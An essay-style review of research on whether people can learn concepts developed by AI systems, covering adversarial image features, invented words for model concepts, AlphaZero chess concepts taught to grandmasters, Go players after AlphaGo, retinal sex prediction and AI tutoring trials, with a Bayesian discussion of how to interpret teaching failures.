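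But people understand what either answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would mean. The difficulty is finding the rule that connects the AI's terms with human ones. Such rules can be short and still take a long time to find. Physicists didn't work out until the nineteenth century that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The situation also differs from Davidson's example of aliens whose language nobody can translate, because researchers can read and change every number inside the AI. There may be cases where no short rule exists, but that possibility is an assumption of the vault story, and the story is not evidence for it.

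### Patterns that people do not see

Experiments with image classifiers provide more direct evidence that machines use concepts we don't. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine give the wrong answer, often a picture changed so slightly that people see no difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the changes exploit patterns that do predict the correct label but are brittle and "incomprehensible to humans". Many researchers had regarded the wrong answers as a malfunction.

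The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered pictures until a classifier gave a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so a person would have thought the training set was full of mistakes. The new network still learnt to classify unaltered pictures well above chance. It must have learnt this from the faint changes, since nothing else in the pictures matched the labels.

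The philosopher Cameron Buckner reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that when the researchers removed these patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on natural images. So the networks had been getting useful information from patterns that, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), look like noise and mean nothing to people.

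Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), tested whether people really see nothing in adversarial images. They showed people images that had fooled computers and asked which of several labels a computer would choose. Buckner reports that for most of the images, people picked the computer's label well above chance. But choosing between labels is easier than coming up with one. Many of the images were also strange patterns that a machine had confidently labelled as objects, and such patterns are much easier to see than the faint changes in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later found that the agreement between people and machines was weaker than it had seemed and depended heavily on which images and labels the experimenters chose.

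There is also some evidence that human vision responds to the faint changes. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that changes designed to fool computers could also push people towards the wrong answer if they saw the picture for only a fraction of a second.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two sources of these patterns. Some are small details, perhaps a fragment of fur texture, that look meaningless alone but occur together with features people recognise. Others are accidents of the dataset. If one camera took most of the cat photographs, a trace of that camera would predict "cat". People who learned about the camera could explain the network's answers, but they would learn nothing new about cats.

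Buckner suggests that people may miss the patterns because our eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because we can't take in a pattern spread across a whole image. Either would be a limit on unaided sight, but a person with a computer can measure any pattern of pixels. They could then use the pattern much as a blind physicist uses the wavelength of red light. They could also say what it consists of if its description were short enough.

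### New words for machine concepts

Naming a machine's concept is one way to learn about it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They give a possible example from the board game Go, the general concept behind a surprising move that the program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They say that people have yet to understand this concept.

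"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" argues that building larger models is unlikely to make human and machine concepts converge. The gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but the paper argues that superhuman machines will probably widen it, because by definition they do things we don't yet know how to do. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar concepts, but not concepts that nobody could learn. The paper even accepts that any concept may be describable in ordinary language, though the description might be long and cumbersome. It argues for new words because short names are easier to combine, as "house" combines with "boat". It also warns that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

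Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well new words work by adding an invented word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted only the new word's numbers until requests that used the word produced answers like their examples. They did this for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers.

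They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the examples. For instance, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2.0 would have closed 98 per cent of that gap (40.9 of 41.7 sentences). Across all seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap.

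The researchers then asked Gemma what each invented word meant. A larger model turned the replies into an instruction, which they gave Gemma in place of the word. The instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But the results varied widely. For answers that use "like" very often, the invented word closed 103 per cent of the gap and the instruction only 32 per cent. The first one-word synonym Gemma offered closed 25 per cent on average.

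The model suggested a particularly odd synonym, "lack", for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. People are familiar with brevity but don't use "lack" to mean brief, so a description can work well on a machine and still mislead a person.

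The experimenters also chose the seven concepts, so the results show that a model can describe concepts people already have. A separate experiment came closer to a machine's own concept by using a new word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Using the word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for giving the model five examples instead. People could ask for these answers, but they still didn't know what made an answer probable.

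*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach such concepts through conversation, starting with what lies just beyond the learner's knowledge. This requires a cooperative model, and the paper recommends other methods for high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive.

### What a model can put into words

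Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that it can readily put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's immediate and later word choices, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gave them one direction for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. They could then check which directions were active to identify words that the model was ready to use but had not written.

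When the model processed the raw sequence of a protein, for example, the words included the protein's biological function. A sequence of hundreds of letters means nothing to most readers, but the model had formed a concept that biologists already use.

These word directions accounted for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but they strongly influenced the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split its representation of each item into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the word directions themselves did so in 88 per cent. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93 per cent of the variation, did so in only 5 per cent.

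The model could also use information that did not appear among these words. Given text with lines of a fixed width, it continued the text and broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". They then replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, and the answer changed to "65". The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines. So a model may be able to put something into words even when it hasn't done so.

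Much of what lay outside the word directions seemed to be routine, such as keeping track of grammar. But the method is poorly suited to finding concepts that people have no name for, because each direction belongs to an existing word or piece of a word. Even "prompt injection", hiding instructions in text that a model reads, appeared as two words. The method also lists concepts without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some readouts, and they don't know whether those were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something they failed to recognise. *J-Space*, a commentary by an outside author, repeats a small example on an open model, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the company's own systems.

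### No word, no use or no ability

A machine concept can be unfamiliar because people have no word for it, don't use it, or can't use it. Only the last of these supports the strong claim, but people sometimes treat any unfamiliar concept as evidence for it.

| What is true of the concept | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| People have no word for it | *Gezelligheid*, a Dutch word for a warm and sociable cosiness, for someone who speaks only English | A longer description may be enough, so this is no evidence for the strong claim |
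| People do not use it | Faint pixel patterns that predict "cat" | People may be able to learn it or measure it with a computer, which would support the weak claim |
| People cannot use it, whatever the aids or teaching | No established example among machine concepts | The strong claim, if a solution depends on it and no other description would do |

Researchers can check whether people have a word for a concept, and watch whether they use the concept when they solve a problem. People who have no word for it and don't use it might still be able to use it, so researchers have to try teaching it to them to find out.

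## Experiments that tried to teach people what a machine had learned

A teaching test measures whether people can apply a machine's concept to new cases after instruction. Donald Michie included such a test in a definition of machine learning in 1988. Under his weak criterion, a program has learnt something if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state the result in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach the result to people, who must then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

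*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Meta-DENDRAL, an early Stanford program that learnt rules for interpreting mass spectra, the measurements that chemists use to identify molecules. Explicit rules like these satisfy the strong criterion. They satisfy the ultra-strong one only if chemists who read them interpret new spectra better than chemists who had only the examples.

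### Short rules

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran such a test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Their program, Metagol, learns logical rules from examples. The concept they taught had the same structure as "grandparent" (x is a grandparent of y if x is a parent of some z who is a parent of y). They presented it as a fact about invented chemical reactions so that participants couldn't draw on what they knew about families. Participants who studied examples couldn't work out the concept, but they could apply it correctly once they had read Metagol's rule.

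These people could represent the rule even though they had failed to find it, as the weak claim predicts. But the rule was very short, and everybody uses its structure when talking about relatives, so we can learn little from this result about concepts that are new to people.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used machine-learnt rules to teach people a simple two-player game. People who read the rules played better than people who practised alone if the rules were short enough to remember and quick enough to apply. Otherwise, they played worse, even though the rules were correct.

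### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero is harder to learn from because it produces no rules. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and its search procedure uses the network to examine possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the network's activations and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

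The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one could expect to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The stronger version had presumably learnt something about these positions that the weaker one had not.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it rated lower, and looked for a direction in the activations that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step. Suppose again that a layer has only two activations. After one move they are (3, 5) on the preferred line and (1, 5) on the other, and after two moves they are (4, 2) and (2, 6). The direction (1, 0) fits because it gives scores of 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2, so the preferred line has more of whatever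 that direction represents. The direction (0, 1) doesn't fit because it gives 5 against 5 and then 2 against 6.

A good plan may also work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. To find directions of that kind, the researchers required the preferred line to score lower instead of higher.

The layers Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 activations, so many directions could fit one pair of lines. To narrow the choice, they looked for directions that were mostly zeros and added comparisons with inferior lines that branched off from the preferred one a few moves later. The method can find only concepts that AlphaZero stores as directions, and it assumes that a single concept explains each plan. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of concepts may exist and that a plan may depend on several.

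### Which concepts they kept

Many of the directions would have been useless for teaching, because they applied to only one position or represented something players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the test positions. They trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others.

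The student improved much more on these unseen positions than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The random positions served as a control, because any lesson from a much stronger player might have helped a little. With ordinary self-play, the student would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to make the same progress.

This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to their rule for choosing the student, and they don't report that the student tried and failed to learn all the rejected concepts. So the figure doesn't mean that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable, even to a machine. Because of this filtering, the grandmasters saw only concepts from a small and favourable selection. Their results can show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learnt, but not whether they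 can learn the rest.

The researchers then checked the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions they needed to reproduce each set of activations. In layer 19 they needed 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23 they needed 6,771 and 6,544. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

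The novelty score depends on which positions occur in grandmasters' games and how AlphaZero's network encodes them. It doesn't measure what grandmasters can represent, or even everything they know. A player may understand an idea but avoid it because he thinks it is bad.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, used "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. The published version still defines the human side as people's "concepts, knowledge, and the capabilities they enable", and describes teaching as expanding the human representational space. This wording makes it easy to confuse the strong claim with the weak one, since people may still be able to learn a concept that is new to them.

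### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

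Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice because players saw it again during the lesson. Each score is therefore out of only 12 to 16 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

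Schut and colleagues print the last two gains as 16 and 6. The difference for the third player comes from rounding. A gain of 6 would be right for the fourth player if he had attempted 16 puzzles after the lesson, but the published count is 15. Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25 to 47 per cent.

One of the concepts involved preparing for a sacrifice long in advance. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This provoked Black into advancing the pawn, which weakened the black king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop and continued developing its other pieces. White stands better in the resulting position,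 but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but combining the two in a position like this was unfamiliar. Another of the concept's puzzles included a pawn advance that the grandmaster called "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

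Schut and colleagues suspect that human players and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. For example, AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, the players already had most of the necessary concepts, and the lesson changed which ones they treated as relevant. That would make AlphaZero's ideas easier to teach, but it would also make the experiment a weaker test of whether people can learn a concept unlike any of their own.

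Nobody could say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture it fully. They also compared the concept's direction with those of familiar concepts and found links with control of space and with recapturing pieces. The grandmaster therefore got better at applying an idea that neither he nor the researchers could state precisely. He gave two right answers out of four, which suggests that he had represented part of the idea at most.

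Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, these results, with their net gain of 11 puzzles, can't produce a standard error below about 0.32. The average is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be unusual if the players had learnt nothing.

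The results for single concepts are much less certain. Only one player attempted each concept, trying about four puzzles before the lesson and four after it, and the two sets may not have been equally hard. A change of one puzzle could easily be luck, so we can't be confident that the players learnt the eight concepts on which they improved, or that they failed to learn the other five.

It is also somewhat unclear what the players learnt. The researchers compared the student network's lessons with lessons based on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might simply have started to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think world champions are less prone to it because they already search for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied the same number of AlphaZero's other surprising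 moves would have helped to settle this.

Schut and colleagues call their human study a preliminary proof of concept, which seems right. They suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Professional Go players have been able to work much like this for years.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo won its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. After the program's next version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the remark and adds that a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version by 89 games to 11 a few months later. Ke was describing how humans had failed for thousands of years to find better strategies. Whether players could learn those strategies from a program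 was a separate question, and researchers soon had a large amount of evidence about it.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and counted a smaller gap between the two as a better decision. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 for each human move. They also recorded how often players made a move that had not appeared earlier in the historical record.

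Professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played new moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. In the published abstract, Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. Many other things had changed since 1950, and comparing decisions before and after the programs appeared can't rule those out as causes.

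The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it had levelled off about two points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

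Another study by Shin and colleagues looked at Go players doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to the new programs. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This is stronger evidence than the dates, although the soldiers may also have had less time for Go.

By early 2017, professionals had been able to study AlphaGo's games against Lee for almost a year, apparently without much effect on their play. Five games are not a lot to learn from, and a game record contains only the moves that were played. Someone with the program at home can enter the move they would have preferred and see what is wrong with it. Better feedback of this kind may explain much of the later improvement, though people can also check any move in an endgame tablebase, and tablebases have often taught them little.

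We can't tell from the historical data how much of the improvement came from principles and how much from memory. A move that a program recommended counts as new the first time a professional plays it, even if the player memorised it the night before. A player who has understood why programs recommend such moves may find a different one during a game, and that counts as new too.

Some of the learning clearly involves set sequences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. He described how AlphaGo Zero, during 40 days of training, rediscovered the opening patterns that people play in the corners of the board, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Players now study these new patterns, which have become standard in top competitions. A player can memorise a corner pattern, but knowing which one suits the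 rest of the board takes judgement.

The most famous move of the match against Lee, the thirty-seventh of the second game, illustrates the difference. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports AlphaGo's estimate that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000. Silver says that players now find it reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it. Both could be right, because players can accept a move and copy it in similar positions without knowing exactly when it works.

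People were also moving towards the machines' style of play before the machines existed. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games and found that the players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often, with a steep rise from 2017. The slow rise before 2017 suggests that players had been finding some of the same moves by themselves, and that the programs sped this up. The steep rise could again reflect copying, understanding or both.

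*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers the period up to 2024, using 31,559 games by 1,852 human players. By then, both amateurs and professionals routinely used the programs to study and to review their games. Both groups had noticeably improved but were still far behind the programs. No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The estimate is rough because programs at that level can only be rated by playing one another.

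Nobody knows what makes up the rest of the gap. Some of it is calculation that a human player can't reproduce during a game, however well they understand the program's ideas. Some may be concepts that nobody has tried to teach, or that players have tried and failed to learn.

People can also lose what a machine has taught them. The study of hybrid social learning arranged players of a planning puzzle in chains, so each could learn from the one before. A program in the chain improved the results of the people right after it, but the gain soon disappeared further down, apparently because people drifted back to their usual way of solving the puzzle. In a later experiment, *Experimental evidence for the propagation and preservation of machine discoveries in human populations* (2025), Brinkmann and colleagues found that groups of people could keep a machine's strategy. They concluded that this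 happens when the strategy is hard to find alone, possible to learn and clearly better than the alternative. The Go programs' openings seem to meet these conditions, since a professional who ignores them will lose games.

### A difference that doctors had never seen

Google researchers reported in 2018 that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it identified which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for more than a century without knowing that this was possible. The task makes a good test of teaching because a patient's sex is easy to check.

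In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's in photographs, then made images highlighting the parts of each photograph that affected its answer. They used these images to form 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up on a third set. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was darker in men.

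The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. After training, their scores rose by an average of more than two and a half standard deviations, a very large effect.

Unlike the grandmasters, the doctors learnt features that someone could name and measure. This makes it easier to say what they learnt, but harder to say whether they learnt it from the network, because people drew guesses from the highlighted images and then tested them with ordinary statistics. Nine of the fourteen guesses were wrong or unconfirmed, and without the tests the doctors would have learnt those along with the five good ones.

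We also don't know whether the network relies on those five differences. It may use others that nobody has thought of, or faint patterns like those in the experiments with altered pictures. But the doctors can now do something they couldn't do before, and a machine led them to it, so this difference is within human reach even if the network uses another method.

### Language models as teachers

AlphaZero could only show its moves, and the retinal network needed researchers to interpret it. A language model can explain itself in words and answer questions, which ought to make it a better teacher. Most trials have used language models to teach existing human knowledge, so they test how well the models teach, not whether people can learn concepts that a machine has developed itself.

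In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues divided 194 physics students at Harvard between an AI tutor and a well-run class, then swapped the groups the following week. The students learnt more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The instructors had designed the tutor carefully and given it worked solutions, so it didn't have to work out the correct answers itself. If a model taught its own discovery, neither it nor the people checking its lessons would have such solutions to rely on.

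Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. A second version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

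Students had an AI's help in practice but not in the exam, so only the exam scores measure what they learnt. A person who gets good results with a superhuman model may likewise represent very little of its solution. Testing this requires taking the model away, or at least asking the person about cases the model hasn't already answered.

A model may also describe its concept in words that would mislead a student, as Gemma did when it offered the word "lack" for a one-sentence answer. A full trial of the teaching conversations that Kim, Hewitt and colleagues proposed would need a concept that people don't already use, learners at the limit of human skill, and new cases with known answers, all of which the AlphaZero study had.

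| Domain | Learners | Gain on new cases | What they did not learn, or nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules (Muggleton and colleagues) | People without prior knowledge of the rule | From failing to find the rule to applying it correctly | Any concept with an unfamiliar structure |
| Chess (Schut and colleagues) | Four current or former world champions | From 25 to 47 per cent of puzzles | No gain on five of 13 concepts; nobody taught the players the concepts that the filters had removed |
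| Go (Shin and colleagues; Choi and colleagues) | Professional players | About two percentage points in the quality of moves | Most of the gap between people and programs; the share due to memory is unknown |
| Sex from retinal photographs (Delavari and colleagues) | 26 ophthalmologists | From chance to well above it | Whatever else the network may use |
| Physics with an AI tutor (Kestin and colleagues) | 194 university students | More than twice the gain from a class | Anything that people did not already know |
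| Mathematics with GPT-4 (Bastani and colleagues) | Nearly 1,000 high-school students | None in the exam, and a loss of 17 per cent with the ordinary chat version | How to solve the problems better without help |

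## What evidence would separate the two claims

The teaching tests had mixed results. A success can refute the strong claim about the solution being taught, but a failure is consistent with both claims, so it shouldn't be counted as support for the strong one.

If someone studies a machine's concept and then applies it correctly to cases they have never seen, the strong claim about that solution is false, however many other people have failed. The strong claim would explain a learner's failure, but so would a poor teacher or a short course. Even a long run of failures couldn't prove the strong claim, because people may still invent a better aid.

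General claims are even harder to test. No number of successes would refute the claim that there is some solution people can't represent, because it may be one that nobody has tried to teach. The claim that people can represent every solution is hard to confirm for the same reason, and hard to refute because that would take a solution that people certainly can't represent. Researchers could still learn something general from a fair sample of solutions, but the AlphaZero study didn't have one, since its filters kept only concepts that another network had been able to learn.

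### How far one result should move us

Bayes' theorem lets us put rough numbers on this asymmetry. We update the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying them by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the result if it is false.

Take a solution that nobody has yet learnt, and give the strong claim about it a probability of 0.2, which means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that teaching is certain to fail if the strong claim is true and fails half the time if it is false. (All these numbers are only for illustration.) One failure then gives

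P(strong claim | failure) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The failure has doubled the odds that people cannot learn the solution, from 1:4 to 1:2. Researchers now try again with a much better course, which would fail only 20 per cent of the time if people could learn the solution. If this course fails too, the odds rise by a factor of five to 5:2, a probability of 0.71.

A success can also mislead, because a learner may guess well or find a shortcut. Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test even when the solution is beyond their reach. If the original lesson had succeeded, the odds on the strong claim would have been multiplied by 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, falling from 1:4 to 1:40, a probability of about 0.02. Allowing for false successes also makes failure slightly less than certain under the strong claim, which changes the 0.33 to 0.32. So in this example it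 takes two failures, one of them after good teaching, to move the odds as far as a single success does.

A failed lesson is stronger evidence that a concept is out of human reach if the lesson would probably have worked with learnable material. If a one-hour lesson in a hard subject would fail 95 per cent of the time even with learnable material, its failure raises the probability that the concept is out of reach only from 0.2 to 0.21. Most stories about experts who couldn't follow a machine are similarly weak evidence. Researchers can estimate how often a method fails with learnable material by using it to teach a comparable concept that other people have already learnt. If that lesson usually fails too, the method is poor at teaching such concepts, and its failure with the machine's concept shows very little about whether people can learn it.

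### Failures that share a cause

We can multiply the odds in this way only if the failures are independent. Suppose half of all teachers always fail and the rest always succeed with material people can learn. After one failure, the probability of the strong claim is 0.33, as before. But if the strong claim is false, this teacher must be one who always fails, so nine more failures with the same teacher would leave the probability at 0.33. One failure with each of ten teachers picked at random would raise it above 0.99.

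In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which the choice of teacher mattered. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit efficiently by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from four always halves the search, while one that separates one from seven gives only about 54 per cent as much information on average.

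One group studied only examples. Another read explanations that language models had written from rules a program had learnt, and a third read short explanations by experts. Everyone then tried new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, which all require the same strategy.

Language models used as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above hand-made ones of a kind that had worked in earlier trials. But people who read the machine-written explanations did no better than people who studied alone. The short expert explanations did help, but only learners who were stronger at the start, and the researchers call these results exploratory. Someone who saw only the results for the machine-written explanations might have concluded that people find this strategy very hard to learn.

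Switching to another language model might not fix the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that models can explain little about why they do well at some things and badly at others, much as native speakers can't state the grammar they follow. We may learn little more from ten failed lessons by ten such models than from one. They suggest that the learner should put hypothetical cases to the model and work out the concept from its answers, which depends less on the model's ability to explain itself.

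### A test that would tell them apart

A test that could separate the claims would first need cases outside the teaching set, including some that look quite unlike the examples. Brinkmann and colleagues met this condition in an experiment with 1,155 people on how groups keep a machine's strategy. Each player chose ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

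The test also needs a control group that gets the same amount of practice without the lesson. Ai and colleagues measure the effect of teaching as the average score of people who had the explanation minus that of people who studied alone. If practice alone accounts for the improvement, the difference will be close to zero. The AlphaZero study had no such group.

Researchers should vary the teacher and the notation as well. Someone who can't multiply XLVII by XXIX may have no trouble with 47 × 29. A machine's concept might likewise be hard to learn from chess puzzles but much easier to learn from a diagram, a new word or a conversation with a coach. If people can learn the concept in even one form, the strong claim is false.

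Some learners should work from memory and others with paper and a computer. If only those with aids succeed, the obstacle was probably working memory or calculation, and the solution is within human reach. But the aids must not supply the answers, as GPT-4 could for the Turkish students during practice.

Giving the same lessons to a machine that doesn't yet have the concept would help separate the two claims. Suppose that in half the test positions, AlphaZero's preferred move is only slightly better than another, and nothing in the lessons helps a student choose between them. Even an ideal student would then get only about 75 per cent right. If the machine does much better than that and people don't, the examples must contain enough information, and researchers can look for the obstacle in the people or in how the lessons present the examples.

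Finally, researchers should test the learners repeatedly and plot their scores against the time they have spent. A single test at the end can't show whether a learner stopped improving weeks ago or is still getting better. Suppose a group gets half the new cases right after ten hours and gains five percentage points every time its hours double. The group would reach 90 per cent after 2,560 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work. With gains of two points per doubling, it would need about ten million hours, or roughly 1,200 years of continuous work. The weak claim is true in both cases if the gains continue, though in the slower case no one would live long enough to reach 90 per cent.

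A plateau in learners' performance would be better evidence for the strong claim, especially if it persisted through every change of teacher, notation, aid and learner. Each change that didn't improve performance would make the claim more likely, provided the failures didn't share a cause. But the evidence would cover only the aids that someone had tried. Learners who level off well above the control group have probably represented part of the solution or found a shortcut that works for some cases.

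### Measuring understanding by prediction

All these comparisons need a score for understanding. Nobody can inspect a learner's mental model directly, so Kim and colleagues propose measuring how well the learner predicts the machine. They treat a concept as a function that gives a value for each input, or for each input and output together. The value might indicate whether a model would rate an answer as good, whether a particular neuron fires, or whether a chess position is an example of "superhuman chess concept 23". The learner guesses the value for a new input, and the researchers compare the guess with the machine's value.

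Researchers call this kind of predictability "simulatability". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version with a control group built in:

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Using a second model in place of a human learner makes the test much cheaper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help human users and language models predict its behavior by comparing their predictions across two phases.

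Prediction fits the definition of representing a solution quite well. A learner who gets new cases right but still finds the concept baffling passes the test, and should, because bafflement is at most a sign of psychological closure. But people can also predict correctly by using a proxy, something that tends to accompany the concept. If a model prefers flowery answers and flowery answers are usually long, a person could do well by counting words.

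Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this in language models that stood in for human learners. The models had to predict how a classifier would label short texts, for example whether it would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which meant that a model that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would score 0.5.

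Some models were given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any information about how it worked. Explanations added little, and Poché and colleagues suspect the models mostly solved the task themselves and happened to get the same texts wrong, though they say this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

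One way to block this shortcut is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that a model has to learn from the explanations. But this created another shortcut. A dummy explanation that revealed only which label stood for which class beat every genuine method the researchers tested. They recommend including such a dummy in future tests, along with extra cases in which the classifier is wrong.

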